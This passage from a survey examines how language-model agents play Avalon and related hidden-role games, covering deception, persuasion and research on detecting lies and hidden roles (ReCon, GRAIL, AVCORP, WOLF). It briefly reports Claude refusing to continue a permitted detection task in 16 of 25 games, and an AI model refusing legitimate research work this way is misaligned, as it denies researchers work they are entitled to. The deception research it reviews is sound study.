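If A and D are the Evil pair, C now accuses A with probability 0.75, because C always does so as Merlin and does so half the time as a Servant. If B and D are the pair, the probability is 0.25. For the other pairs, it stays the same. The probability that A and D are the Evil pair rises to 32.6%, and the probability that B and D are falls to 10.9%. The probability of being Evil is then 50% for A and 63% for B.

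The accusation still counts more heavily against B, but the gap has narrowed from 35 points to 13. The gap would close if Evil players accused their partners 25% of the time. Above that rate, the accusation would count against A, as C claims it should.

Erin can also act on C's accusation by choosing a team of herself, B and C, which has no Evil players if A and D are the Evil pair. The chance of this is 32.6%, regardless of how often Evil players accuse their partners. Without the accusation, her best team had a 21.7% chance of having no Evil players. Because Merlin tells the truth, Erin gains from listening to C even though C may well be lying.

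### Why Merlin can't just tell the truth

The Assassin hears the same accusation and already knows whether it is right. Suppose that A and D are the Evil pair. To the Assassin, Erin, B and C are each Merlin with probability 1/3 at first. If C were Merlin, C would always have named A, while a Servant would have done so only half the time. After the accusation, C is Merlin with probability 1/2, and Erin and B with probability 1/4 each, so an Assassin who understands Merlin's habit will name C.

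Merlin's honest accusation makes the quest more likely to succeed but lowers Good's chance of winning the game. Erin knows that she isn't Merlin, so she gives the Assassin's guess a two-thirds chance of being right. If the whole game depended on this one team and this one guess, Good would win with probability 32.6% × 1/3, or 10.9%. Without the accusation, Erin's team would be clean only 21.7% of the time, but the Assassin would have to guess blindly among three players, so Good would win with probability 21.7% × 2/3, or 14.5%.

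A real game has more rounds, so Merlin can spread hints out and mix in mistakes. But helping Good still conflicts with staying hidden, because the Assassin can check whether each hint is accurate and the Servants can't. Ellawela's prompt tells the model playing Merlin to help Good win "WITHOUT revealing your identity", and leaves the model to work out how.

Merlin's moves can reveal his role as much as his words can. Serrino and colleagues describe a game in which a human Merlin kept proposing teams with no Evil player on them. The quests succeeded, and the DeepRole Assassin correctly identified him without reading any chat. In another game, which Good won, a human Servant had worked out who was Evil and could not understand why a Good teammate kept voting against teams with no Evil player. The teammate was Merlin, and Serrino and colleagues interpret those votes as an attempt to look ignorant.

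The Servants can help by being harder to tell apart from Merlin. *InMind* (2025), which studies how well language models pick up individual styles of play in Avalon, says in its description of the roles that a Loyal Servant should avoid revealing too much suspicion, to protect Merlin's cover. A Servant can also do the opposite and feign certainty to draw the Assassin's guess. If Erin says "I'm certain it's A and D" for this reason, she is lying, as a Minion might.

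The bluff can hurt her own side, because everyone hears it, not just the Assassin it is meant for. Merlin knows to ignore it, but it may mislead the other Servant into voting down a team with no evil players.

### If Merlin could whisper

In *Hidden-Role Games*, Carminati, Zhang and colleagues (2023) calculated how often Good can win with the best possible communication. In their model, players can talk publicly, and any two can also exchange private messages without limits on number or length. The others can see that a message was sent but not what it contains.

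In another respect the calculation is pessimistic about Good, because it assumes that the Evil players know Good's entire strategy in advance and respond as well as possible. Carminati and colleagues argue that they need this assumption because otherwise the Good players could agree on a secret password, and anyone who didn't know it would be exposed in the first round.

Without Merlin and the Assassin, Good wins exactly 30% of five-player games. Panchekha's *Solving Resistance* explains why Good can't do better, in a correction to an earlier answer of 80%. The Evil players can let every two-player quest succeed, which reveals nothing, and sabotage every three-player quest they are on. Good then has three tries to find the one all-Good team among the ten possible teams of three.

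Good can also guarantee its 30% chance of winning. In one of their proofs, Carminati and colleagues use a plan that starts with a list of three teams of three. The players send the first team, or two of its members when the quest takes two, until a quest fails. Then they switch to the second team, and if another quest fails, they switch to the third. If the all-Good team is anywhere on the list, at most two quests fail and Good wins.

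The players could agree on such a list by seat number before the roles are dealt, then follow it in silence. The three Good players always have enough votes to reject any proposal that departs from it, so unlimited private messages don't improve Good's chances in this version of the game. Players can only pass on what they know, and the Servants know nothing about one another. Erin could benefit from an ignorant C's accusation only because the Evil players had a predictable habit, which they wouldn't have if they played their best.

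A similar result holds for Mafia. According to *Vote-Left* (2026), Braverman, Etesami and Mossel showed that a majority with no informed member can do no better than eliminate players at random, provided that all players make the random choice together. In open discussion, the last person to speak could steer that choice.

Adding Merlin and the Assassin raises Good's chances from 30% to 66.7%. The Good players can use *secure multi-party computation*, a set of cryptographic methods that let a group compute a joint result from private inputs without revealing who contributed what. This works here because more than half of the players are honest. Merlin enters the names of the three Good players. Each Evil player may also pose as Merlin and enter a false team, so the computation produces at most three teams, without showing who entered which. The players then try these teams in random order,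 as with the list above. At most two quests fail, so Good always gets its three successes.

The Assassin learns nothing useful from this. One of the teams is the true Good team, which the Assassin already knew, and the Evil players invented the others. The Assassin has to guess among three players and is right a third of the time, so Good wins the other two-thirds of games.

Players had already proposed something like this in a 2014 thread on Board Games Stack Exchange about whether Avalon has an optimal solution. One answer suggested that the players exchange encrypted messages in front of everyone. Another contributor replied that all the Evil players could pose as Merlin and denounce the player they thought was the real Merlin. If they guessed right, their claims would look just like his. But with two Evil players, that leaves only three teams to try, and Good can still win after two failures.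 Other readers objected that the scheme violated the spirit of the game, and that few people would enjoy exchanging cryptographic keys before playing.

### When Merlin knows less

Carminati and colleagues also solved versions with Mordred, an Evil player whom Merlin can't see. The table shows their results for five players.

| Special roles | Good gets three successes | Assassin then finds Merlin | Good wins |
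|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | No Assassin | 30% |
| Merlin | 100% | 33% | 67% |
| Merlin and one Mordred | 67% | 39% | 41% |
| Merlin and two Mordreds | 50% | 44% | 28% |
| Merlin, Mordred, Percival and Morgana | 90% | 38% | 56% |

In the fourth row, Merlin knows nothing about who is Evil. Good still wins 28% of the time, because Merlin holds a card that only one Good player can hold. If he were no more useful than a Servant, Good would get three successes 30% of the time and survive the Assassin two-thirds of the time, for a total of 20%. If just one player claims to be Merlin, the others can build their teams around that player. Six possible teams include him, so three tries succeed half the time. But the choice of teams then helps reveal who he is, and the Assassin finds him more often than by guessing.

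A claim can thus carry information even if nobody can check it and the speaker knows nothing else. Carminati and colleagues give a simpler example that needs only public talk. Three players, one of them Evil, have to elect a Good player. If the two Good cards look identical, the Evil player can always pretend to be Good, and the others choose correctly at most two-thirds of the time. If instead one Good card has a star and the other a moon, and everyone claims to hold one of them, the Evil player has to make the same claim as one of the Good players. The player whose claim is unique is certainly Good, so the Good players can win every time.

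Real Avalon decks have this loophole because the ordinary Good cards typically carry different pictures. Players at all levels follow a strong convention against using the pictures.

### Between silence and whispering

With Merlin in the game, five silent DeepRole agents won 34.4% of the time as Good, and perfect private communication would allow 66.7%. The 32-point difference isn't a reliable estimate of what talk is worth, because 66.7% is a proven optimum and 34.4% is how one program did against copies of itself. DeepRole's method doesn't guarantee an equilibrium in games with more than two players, as Serrino and colleagues acknowledge. The rules also differed. In Serrino and colleagues' version, Evil wins after five rejected teams, while in Carminati and colleagues' version the fifth team goes on the mission automatically. The only certain result for silent play is that Good can win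 at least 20% of the time, by following the list of three teams and having Merlin behave like a Servant.

Ordinary Avalon talk is public, and that case remains open. Carminati and colleagues show that, for hidden-role games in general, computing the best result with only public messages is hard. They note that public messages would be as good as private ones if the players could encrypt them and the Evil players couldn't break the code. Software agents could easily encrypt their messages, but in most language-model versions of Avalon they speak a few sentences of plain English in front of everyone, including the Assassin.

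Human players on ProAvalon had the same kind of public chat, and Good won 40.3% of the all-human games in Serrino and colleagues' data. That is six percentage points more than in games between silent DeepRole agents, but the humans may have differed from the agents in many other ways, including how well they hid as Evil players. Measuring the value of chat would require the same players to play with and without it.

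## How language-model agents have played Avalon

AvalonBench, a 2023 benchmark by Light and colleagues, put a language model in one seat of a five-player game and rule-based bots in the other four, with and without discussion. The main model tested was GPT-3.5, which powered ChatGPT at the time. It is now several generations out of date, so its scores are a poor guide to current models, but they show how misleading an Avalon win rate can be.

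### ChatGPT against the bots

The bots base their decisions on the number of Fail cards. The Servant bot approves only the teams most likely to be all Good, using the elimination method that gave Erin her 60%. The Merlin bot backs only teams without an Evil player. The Assassin bot sabotages every quest it joins and, at the end, names a Good player at random. The Minion bot also sabotages quests, except when the Assassin is on the same team, on the assumption that the Assassin will play Fail. In games with discussion, a language model wrote each bot's lines, but the discussion did not affect the bots' moves.

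| Assassin | Evil wins | By failing three quests | By naming Merlin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bot | 61.8% | 42.7% | 19.1% |
| ChatGPT without discussion | 26.7% | 20.0% | 6.7% |
| ChatGPT with discussion | 66.7% | 0% | 66.7% |

ChatGPT's win rate of 66.7% is slightly higher than the bot's 61.8%, but ChatGPT played only 30 games, so the difference could easily be chance. The results also show no sign of skilled deception. Good completed three quests in every game with discussion, so ChatGPT won only by naming Merlin. It was right two times in three, twice as often as a random guess would be. Light and colleagues suspect that the language models gave away their roles when they talked, in which case ChatGPT could have identified Merlin just from what they said.

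The bots also ignored the chat, so ChatGPT's lies could not deceive anyone or get it onto a team. Wins by sabotage fell from 20% to zero, which must therefore be due to ChatGPT's own moves or to luck. ChatGPT may have played Success more often after acting loyal in the discussion. If so, the Minion bot would have made this worse, because it left the sabotage to ChatGPT whenever they were on a quest together.

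As a Servant, ChatGPT won 11.1% of its games without discussion and 22.2% with it, while a bot in the same seat won 38.2%. (Neither of ChatGPT's win rates is possible over 30 games, so the true number of games is unclear.) Discussion improved the Servants' guesses about who was Good or Evil, which were right 76.0% of the time with it and 60.7% without it, compared with 71.8% for the bots. Light and colleagues conclude that the model could work out players' identities from the discussion but could not use this knowledge to make good decisions.

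When ChatGPT played all five seats, Evil won 83.3% of 60 games, 48.3% by failing quests and 35% by naming Merlin. Yet the Evil players often gave themselves away. One Assassin recommended a teammate, who was actually a Servant, for "loyalty and dedication to the cause of Evil". Light and colleagues say they told the models not to reveal their identities. But the prompt that assigned each player's role also included the line "do not pretend to be other roles throughout the game", which an Evil player could reasonably take as an instruction to be open. Deception can't explain much of Evil's success, since it won five games out of six despite mistakes like this.

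### ReCon: drafting a message and rereading it

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Avalon's Game of Thoughts*, tried to stop models from exposing themselves and from falling for other players' lies. Their method, Recursive Contemplation (ReCon), needs no further training. It splits each turn into five steps:

1. The agent guesses the other players' roles from the discussion, its private information and its previous guesses.
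2. It privately writes down what it thinks of the situation.
3. It drafts a message.
4. It considers how players in the other roles, both Good and Evil, would interpret the draft.
5. It revises its thoughts and the message, and sends only the revised message.

In one example, a model playing Merlin without ReCon objected to a team by saying he was Merlin and knew the team included an Evil player. With ReCon, the model expressed doubts about the team without saying how it knew. In another example, an Assassin argued for replacing a Good player with an Evil one to make the team more "balanced". The model accepted the argument without ReCon but rejected it with ReCon.

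Wang and colleagues compared ReCon with chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model reasons step by step before answering. They used ChatGPT and Claude 2, and tested versions of ReCon with parts removed. The complete method had the highest success rate in every setting. The two steps in which the model considers other players' points of view helped most on the Good side. Revising the draft helped most on the Evil side, probably because Evil players have more to hide.

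To evaluate the messages, the researchers generated more than 2,300 responses for Good players from 20 games. GPT-4 then compared the different versions on six qualities, including logic, persuasiveness and concealment of private information. It preferred ReCon to chain-of-thought prompting on all six. However, thinking privately before drafting made the messages less persuasive than the researchers had expected, because they became shorter and contained fewer rallying cries. Considering other players' views improved concealment only when the agent used both the drafting and revision stages. GPT-4 judged only the text, and a message it rates as persuasive may not change any player's vote.

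ReCon's effect on who wins is less clear. With chain-of-thought prompting on both sides, Good won 15.0% of games and Evil won 85.0%. With ReCon on both sides, Good reportedly won 19.4% and Evil 70.6%. These add up to only 90%, so they may come from different sets of games, or some games may have had no result. Good's gain could be from about 4 to 14 percentage points. Wang and colleagues take the figures as a sign that ReCon helps players who detect deception more than it helps those who practise it, though Good still lost most games.

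ReCon also didn't make up for a model's weak logic. If one of the two players Percival sees proposes a team that includes the other, the proposer is probably the impostor, Morgana, since Merlin would not normally pick a player he knows is Evil. A model playing Percival missed this, although Wang and colleagues say a proficient human would spot it quickly.

A broader early study, *LLM-Based Agent Society Investigation* (2023), examined deception, leadership, persuasion, teamwork and confrontation in Avalon, and analysed how an agent's design affects these behaviours.

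### GRAIL: separating the logic from the talk

ReCon uses the language model for both the logic and the talking. In GRAIL, the system from *Bayesian Social Deduction with Graph-Informed Language Models*, a separate program estimates who is Evil, while the language model reads the chat for clues and writes the agent's messages.

The program uses a *factor graph*, a network of unknown quantities and the rules that connect them. The unknowns are the roles of the other five players. One rule requires exactly two players to be Evil. Another uses a small neural network to estimate each player's chance of being Evil from the teams, votes and quest results so far. The neural network was trained on more than 100,000 human games without their chat. For each player, GRAIL then compares the most likely set of roles in which that player is Evil with the most likely set in which that player is Good.

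GRAIL uses the chat to adjust each player's starting probability of being Evil. The language model takes the latest messages and GRAIL's current estimates as input, and outputs whether each player's probability should go up, go down or stay the same. "Up" raises the starting probability from 0.5 to 0.5 + β, and "down" lowers it to 0.5 − β. The researchers set β close to zero in early rounds, when there is little evidence, and raise it later. They don't have the model output an exact probability because language models often handle numbers badly.

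A simplified example shows how much one adjustment by the language model can matter. Suppose the neural network puts the chance of being Evil at 65% for A, 60% for B, 40% for C, and 30% each for D and E. It judges each player separately, so the chances don't have to add up to 200%. A pair's score is the product of the two players' odds of being Evil, which for A and B is (0.65/0.35) × (0.60/0.40), or 2.79. The language model then reads the chat and answers "up" for C. With β at 0.2, this sets C's starting probability to 0.7, which multiplies C's odds by 0.7/0.3.

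| Evil pair | Score before the nudge | Score after the nudge |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 2.79 | 2.79 |
| A and C | 1.24 | 2.89 |
| B and C | 1.00 | 2.33 |

Before the nudge, the best pair with C scores 1.24 and the best pair without C scores 2.79, so GRAIL's estimate is 1.24/(1.24 + 2.79), or 31%, for C and 69% for B. After the nudge, its estimates are 51% for C and 49% for B.

GRAIL approves a team only if it rates every member as more likely Good than Evil. It would previously have accepted C and rejected B, but now it narrowly accepts B and rejects C, although its language model's assessment of B has not changed. If A and B are the Evil pair, a convincing accusation against C can therefore help B get onto the next quest.

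In tests without human players, four agents of one type played Good and two of another type played Evil, with 20 games per pairing. GRAIL and ReCon ran on GPT-4.1, while the reasoning models DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o4-mini made their own decisions. The table gives Good's win rate.

| Good team | Random Evil team | ReCon as Evil | DeepSeek-R1 as Evil | o4-mini as Evil |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRAIL | 95% | 45% | 70% | 90% |
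| DeepSeek-R1 | 90% | 35% | 70% | 90% |
| ReCon | 80% | 15% | 50% | 25% |
| o4-mini | 70% | 5% | 25% | 50% |

On average, GRAIL won 75% of its games, DeepSeek-R1 71% and ReCon 43%. Without the games against the opponent that moves at random, these averages fall to 68%, 65% and 30%. GRAIL and DeepSeek-R1 are effectively tied, with 60 and 57 wins in 80 games each. But GRAIL generates only about 4,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) per game, compared with about 45,000 for the reasoning agents.

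GRAIL also needs capable teammates, since even an agent that reasons well has only one vote in six. Against ReCon and o4-mini, a team of four ReCon agents won 20% of its games, and replacing one of them with GRAIL raised the win rate only to 23%. A team of three GRAIL agents and one ReCon agent won 65%.

### What the chat adds to GRAIL

GRAIL's factor graph still won 75% of games without the chat when paired with a small Llama model of 8 billion parameters. The full system did better than either the graph or the language model alone, and the language model alone did much worse at smaller sizes. The chat also helped GRAIL reach confident beliefs by the third quest instead of the fourth or fifth.

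The chat's usefulness depends on how well the model interprets it. The researchers scored the models' "up" answers as attempts to identify Evil players, using the F1 score, which is 1 for perfect detection. Llama models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters scored 0.47, 0.60 and 0.73. Raising β, the weight given to these answers, from 0.05 to 0.25 reduced the accuracy of GRAIL's beliefs from 0.89 to 0.76 with the smallest model. With the largest, accuracy stayed between 0.88 and 0.90.

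Some models without a factor graph were too easy to persuade. When the largest Llama played as Good and made all its own decisions, it won less often than the 70-billion-parameter version. The researchers found Good agents in the chat agreeing to requests from Evil agents, such as "I should be in the party."

Agents on the Good team also said many false things without meaning to deceive. The researchers had GPT-4.1 check messages against the game record for mistakes, such as placing a player on a quest they hadn't joined. It found mistakes in 9% of GRAIL's messages with the largest Llama and 25% with the smallest. The rate for the full-size DeepSeek-R1 was 20%. A listener who treats every false statement about the record as evidence of Evil would accuse many loyal players.

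### Fifteen games against people

The researchers also tested GRAIL with human players, holding 15 sessions of two games each with 44 students in total. In each game, two people played Evil, and one person played Good alongside three AI agents. One session was a person short, so an extra agent filled the seat. The agents were GRAIL in one game of each session and o4-mini in the other. To hide the agents' presence, the researchers ran two groups in the same room at once and added typing delays to the agents' messages. Some participants still realized that they were not playing only with people.

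Good won 10 of 15 games with GRAIL (67%) and 4 of 15 with o4-mini (27%). The difference is not quite statistically significant at the usual 0.05 level (p = 0.054). Ten wins in 15 games is consistent with a true win rate from about 42% to 85%.

The comparison was fairly easy for GRAIL. Its opponents were novices, and o4-mini had been the weakest of the three language-model agents that GRAIL faced in the earlier tests. DeepSeek-R1 would have been a better comparison, but the researchers found its service too slow and unreliable for live games. They also ran no games with an all-human Good team, so the 67% doesn't show that GRAIL wins more often than people would. However, GRAIL's votes separated all-Good teams from the others more accurately than the human players' votes did.

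The human Evil players rated the Good players' comments for helpfulness on a five-point scale. They gave GRAIL an average of 3.9, human players 3.6 and o4-mini 3.0. The researchers nevertheless say that GRAIL often failed to explain its reasoning persuasively and that several copies on one team tended to repeat themselves.

When GRAIL played against people rather than other agents, it was less certain about who was Evil, and the chat affected its beliefs more. The researchers conclude that people are better at deception than the language models they tested.

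GRAIL plays only Good characters without special roles, so it can share its suspicions freely. The researchers say that playing Merlin would require the agent to reason about how others see it. ReCon's fourth step is meant to do this kind of reasoning.

### Results from 2026

*Secret Robot* (2026), a Princeton senior thesis, tested language models as Evil players in games with humans. It randomly assigned games to three conditions that differed in the number of AI agents on the Evil team. Evil teams with an AI agent did far worse than all-human ones, and teams of one human and one AI agent did especially badly.

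The poor results of the mixed teams suggest that the partners struggled to coordinate, in addition to the AI agents being weak at deception. If weak deception were the only problem, a team with two AI agents should do worse than a team with one. Evil players can't openly discuss who should play Fail or how to defend each other, so each has to guess what the other will do. In AvalonBench and the ReCon experiments, Evil won more than 80% of games when both sides used the same ordinary prompting, but its opponents were also language models.

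Another thesis, *Towards Socially Intelligent Multi-Agent Systems* (Mirakhor, 2026, Carnegie Mellon), tested directly whether wins reflect deception. Mirakhor ran more than 8,700 games of *Among Us* with 21 language models and recorded the agents' beliefs at fixed points during meetings, which made it possible to measure how well an agent detected or deceived others without relying on who won.

Crewmates' ratings, which were based on wins, correlated strongly with their skill at detecting impostors (0.81). Impostors' ratings correlated less with skill at deception (0.22) than with survival (0.47). With 20 models, a correlation of 0.22 is consistent with either no relationship or a moderate one. Even so, none of the 21 models deceived successfully by Mirakhor's measure when playing against copies of itself, yet some won more often than others. Larger open models were better at detection than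 smaller ones, but no better at deception. These results may not carry over to Avalon, because impostors can also win by killing.

There is much less evidence about how current models play Avalon with Merlin and the Assassin. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) include this version, with GPT-5.4 as an opponent, among the six games in *Co-Evolving LLM Decision and Skill Bank Agents for Long-Horizon Tasks*. Their agent, built on an 8-billion-parameter model, develops a library of tactics from its own games. Each entry describes when to use a tactic, what steps to take and when to abandon it. They report that the agent is competitive with leading models in the multiplayer games, but this doesn't show whether it succeeds by talking better or by choosing better moves.

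Ellawela's GPT-5.1 agents also played with both special roles, and they delayed their sabotage more often at higher reasoning effort. Saad and colleagues tested the newer GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, but only on identifying Evil players from transcripts. There appear to be no published win rates for models this recent in the full game.

### What a win rate mixes together

An agent's win rate depends heavily on which side it plays. When bots filled every seat in AvalonBench, Evil won 61.8% of games and Good won 38.2%. ChatGPT won 66.7% of games as Assassin, only about 5 points more than a bot in that seat, and 22.2% as Servant, 16 points less than a bot. The gap between its two win rates mostly reflects the imbalance of the game. Win rates also depend on the rules, since GRAIL's team had four Good players and faced no Assassin.

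An agent's win rate can depend heavily on its opponents. The same GRAIL agent won 95% of its games against a random Evil team and 45% against ReCon. An agent that does well against opponents who reveal their roles may do badly against those who don't.

Logic also accounts for a large part of the result. A Servant that learns to rule out impossible teams will win more often even if its messages don't change. GRAIL's results without the chat show how well an agent can play using only the public record.

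Talking well in Avalon takes several skills. ChatGPT won as Assassin by picking up what others revealed, which is a different skill from hiding a role or persuading someone to approve a team. To measure persuasion, researchers could pause a game before a vote, replace one message and see how the vote changes. Recording the players' beliefs before and after each message would also show whether a lie worked, even if the liar lost.

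If two agents' true win rates are 45% and 55%, a study needs about 390 games with each agent to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Most of the Avalon comparisons between language-model agents described here used between 15 and 80 games.

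## Detecting deceptive messages and hidden roles

An agent can win at Avalon without detecting any deception, so researchers also test detection separately. They give a model the transcript of a game and ask which players are Evil, or they show it one message and ask whether that message is deceptive. A detector can do well at one of these tasks and badly at the other.

### Evil players often tell the truth

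Knowing who is Evil doesn't settle which messages are deceptive, because Evil players say many true things and Good players may lie to protect Merlin. *Long-Horizon Dialogue Understanding for Role Identification in the Game of Avalon* (Stepputtis, Campbell and colleagues, 2023) introduced Avalon-NLU, the set of 20 human games that Clay and colleagues later used. Each game had six players, two of them Evil. Of the 2,384 messages, 429 (about 18%) count as deceptive. If the Evil players wrote roughly a third of all messages, or about 795, then at most 54% of their messages were deceptive, assuming they wrote all 429. A detector that knew every role and flagged every Evil message would therefore be wrong about almost half the messages it flagged.

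The same data can't show how often Good players lie. Stepputtis and colleagues gave deception labels only to untruthful messages from Evil players, so a Merlin who falsely claims to know nothing doesn't count as deceptive. Clay and colleagues labeled their Mafia data by the speaker's role, and *Tells of a Lying Machine* (2026) does the same with Chinese dialogue from the similar game Werewolf. The paper cautions that its labels are assigned roles rather than verified intentions, and that the work shouldn't be treated as a deployable lie detector.

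### Early results on human games

Players in Avalon-NLU took turns typing, and the researchers asked them to communicate only through the chat. Evil won 13 of the 20 games, nine of them by naming Merlin. Stepputtis and colleagues then asked GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to label each player in six of the games as good, evil or Merlin. People who had not played in those games read the same logs for comparison.

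The answers were scored with F1, which combines precision (the share of accusations that are right) and recall (the share of Evil players who are accused). People scored 0.72 at identifying Evil players. GPT-4 scored 0.58 when it had the whole chat and the game record, compared with 0.34 for random guessing.

GPT-4 scored 0.55 with the chat alone and 0.33, no better than guessing, with only the record of teams, votes and quest results. DeepRole had already shown that a program can learn a lot from such a record, so GPT-4 probably couldn't reason well enough to use it. These models are now several generations old, and six games are too few for precise scores, but the results gave later researchers a human standard to aim for.

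Stepputtis and colleagues also found that Evil players who lied more often were more likely to identify Merlin (p = 0.015). They suspect that Merlin gives himself away by contradicting the lies, which would mean that a lie can help Evil even when nobody believes it. However, they looked for several such patterns in only 20 games, so this one may be due to chance.

### Does the earlier conversation help?

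A message such as "I was happy with that team" may look harmless unless the reader knows that the speaker had argued against the team. Clay and colleagues tested whether the earlier conversation helps models judge single messages. Each model judged every message in Avalon-NLU twice, once alone and once with all the earlier messages from the game.

Three of the models were older types that classify text instead of writing it. Without the history, all three labeled every message as true, which made them 82% accurate even though they caught no deception. Adding the history did not help them.

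The fourth model was Gemini 2.0 Flash. The first two rows of the table are from the paper, and the others follow from them and the 82/18 split between true and deceptive messages. Balanced accuracy is the average of the success rates on the two kinds of message, so a coin toss scores 50%.

| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Message alone | With earlier messages |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 37.8% | 69.5% |
| Balanced accuracy | 52.0% | 52.5% |
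| True messages it called true | 30% | 79% |
| Deceptive messages it caught | 74% | 26% |
| "Deceptive" verdicts that were right | 19% | 21% |

With the history, Gemini's accuracy rose by almost 32 percentage points, nearly all because it answered "true" more often, which is usually correct in this data. Clay and colleagues conclude that the history improves detection, though they acknowledge that Gemini caught far fewer deceptive messages with it. About four out of five of Gemini's accusations were wrong with or without the history. On a smaller sample with equal numbers of true and deceptive messages, none of the five prompts the researchers tried reached 55% accuracy.

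The experiment therefore gives almost no evidence that context helped Gemini tell the two kinds of message apart, but it doesn't show that context is useless. The prompt asked for a one-word answer, which left the model no room to compare a message with earlier ones, and a recent reasoning model might make better use of the same history. Unreliable labels would also limit even a good detector's score.

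### AVCORP and its 37 tactics

Saad and colleagues created AVCORP to train a detector of Evil players. In each of its 250 synthetic games, one Good player is the Investigator, who hears the other four speak after each quest and then must identify the two who are Evil. The researchers labeled the other players' messages, 4,000 in total, with one of 37 tactics each, and grouped the tactics by the speaker's goal.

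| Speaker's purpose | Who may use it | Examples | Messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative | Good only | Evidence sharing, honest mistake | 1,814 |
| Defensive | Either side | Half-truths, deflection | 576 |
| Opportunistic or adversarial | Evil only | Cherry-picking, misleading emphasis, hard lying | 1,610 |

A second dimension describes how a message treats the truth, from openly sharing facts to asserting something the speaker knows is false. Evil players wrote 2,000 of the messages, and 515 of these used an Evil-only tactic that works by sharing facts openly, such as giving accurate details that distract from what matters. Only 122 used an Evil-only tactic that works by asserting a known falsehood. A detector that checked only for false statements would miss most of the deception in this corpus.

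For each game, a program first fixed the roles, teams, votes and quest results. After the tactics for each round were set, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each wrote dialogue to fit them, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose the better version.

GPT-5.4 then wrote the Investigator's *reasoning trace* for every round without seeing the true roles. For each player, the trace gives a case for the player being Good, a case for the player being Evil, and a level of suspicion. It also describes what each player believes and, for strong suspects, what they want others to believe. It ends with a statement to the group and a list of suspects. GPT-5.4 wrote two versions of each trace, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 picked one. In 233 of the 250 games, the last list of suspects in the chosen traces was exactly the right pair.

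The researchers used 225 of the games to train Qwen3-8B, a small open model. It first learned to imitate the chosen traces, then wrote 16 answers to each prompt. Training favoured the answers that scored best on measures such as whether the Evil players drew more suspicion than the Good ones. The best version also learned to name each speaker's tactic. The table shows how often each detector named both Evil players, and nobody else, at the end of the 25 remaining games.

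| Detector | Games solved out of 25 |
|---|---|
| The corpus's own reasoning traces | 23 |
| Qwen3-8B, best trained version | 18 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 18 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 16 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 12 |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained, same prompt | 12 |
| Two names at random | About 4 |

The trained model improved by six games and matched a far larger one. However, it had trained on 225 games produced by the same process, while the researchers gave the frontier models no such training. They also reworded the prompt for Claude alone after it refused to continue in 16 of the 25 games, apparently because the request for a "reasoning trace" looked like an attempt to extract its private reasoning.

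The ranking is uncertain because it rests on only 25 games. Solving 18 of them is consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 52% to 86%. The researchers also chose the best of several trained versions by its score on these same games, which tends to make the chosen version look better than it is.

### The same detectors on human games

Saad and colleagues also tested the detectors on the 20 Avalon-NLU games from the position of a Loyal Servant. The trained versions named exactly the right pair in 20% to 47% of games, and the one that had solved 72% of the synthetic games solved 35% of these. The untrained model scored 40% with one prompt and 20% with another. With a shorter prompt that gave less guidance, each trained model solved between one and six of the 20 games. The researchers did not run the frontier models on these games.

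They instead stress that every trained version had a higher F1 than the untrained model across all rounds of the human games. The trained versions scored between 0.53 and 0.60, compared with 0.43 and 0.46 without training. But F1 can reward a detector for naming more people. A detector that accused all five other players in every round would have a recall of 100% and a precision of 40%, for an F1 of 0.57. Four of the eight trained versions scored less than that. Training made the model name more suspects, which is the main reason it caught more Evil players.

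### How much of the evidence is in the talk?

To find out what the dialogue adds, Saad and colleagues counted the Evil pairs still possible after the last quest. In one game, the Investigator and P4 go on the first quest and it fails, so P4 must be Evil. The second quest, with P2, P3 and P5, fails too. P4's partner could be any of these three, so three pairs remain.

The quest results left a single possible pair in only 12 of the 250 games. In the other 238, a random guess among the remaining pairs would be right 29% of the time, while the reasoning traces were right 93% of the time. Saad and colleagues conclude that the dialogue provides most of the evidence.

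This probably overstates how useful talk is in real play, because the models that wrote the dialogue knew the speakers' roles and had to follow assigned tactics. About 86% of the messages used a tactic that only one side was allowed to use, so a reader who recognizes the tactic also learns the speaker's role. A human Minion has a strong incentive to avoid such tells by sharing evidence and reasoning aloud like a Servant.

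The 29% baseline also leaves out votes and proposals, which carry information too. Under the published rule for generating votes, a Good player never votes against the first team, because nobody is under suspicion yet. An Evil player who is left off an all-Good team votes against it one time in five. A vote against the first team would therefore prove that the voter is Evil and that everyone on the team is Good. GPT-5.4 had no reason to know this when it wrote the traces, but a model trained on 225 games could learn it. The same inference would fail with real players, who vote against first teams for many reasons.

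The choice of traces may have raised the 93% figure. In 79% of cases, both versions of a trace passed all the checks, and the judge, who could see the true roles, chose the version closer to them. Two people who did not know the roles reviewed 100 of the pairs. One agreed with the judge on 96 and the other on 97, so the effect is probably small.

A more direct test would run the same detector on the game record without the dialogue, as GRAIL's researchers did with their system. The difference in success would measure how much the dialogue helped this detector.

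### Lying and detection in Werewolf

Detection scores also depend on how often players lie. In *WOLF*, Agarwal, Rana and colleagues (2025) set out to measure lying and detection separately in games of Werewolf between language models. Each game has two werewolves and six other players, including a Seer, who can secretly inspect one player's role each night. After every public statement, the speaker privately records whether it was deceptive, and the other players record whether they think it was. The researchers treat the speaker's answer as the correct one.

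This lets a researcher compare how often a model deceives with how often it notices deception, but the paper's numbers conflict. The summary reports 7,320 statements, with werewolves deceptive in 31% of their turns. The main results cover 324 statements, about ten games' worth at the stated average, although the researchers ran 100 games. In these results, werewolves labeled 76% of their own statements deceptive.

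Villagers labeled 71% of their own messages deceptive, which is surprising because they have so little to hide. The instructions counted leaving out relevant information as deception, so the models may have labeled ordinary caution as deceptive. Having speakers label their own messages means no outsider has to guess their intentions, but the labels are reliable only if the models report those intentions accurately.

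Speakers marked 69% of all statements as deceptive, so a listener who called every statement deceptive would have had a precision and an accuracy of 69%. The listeners' reported precision of 72% was only slightly higher, and their overall accuracy of 52% was lower.

The players' suspicion scores give a similar result. Researchers often summarize such scores with the *AUROC*, the chance that a randomly chosen deceptive statement gets a higher score than a randomly chosen honest one. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect detector gives 1. The listeners in WOLF had AUROCs between 0.55 and 0.58.

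### Reading a model's activations

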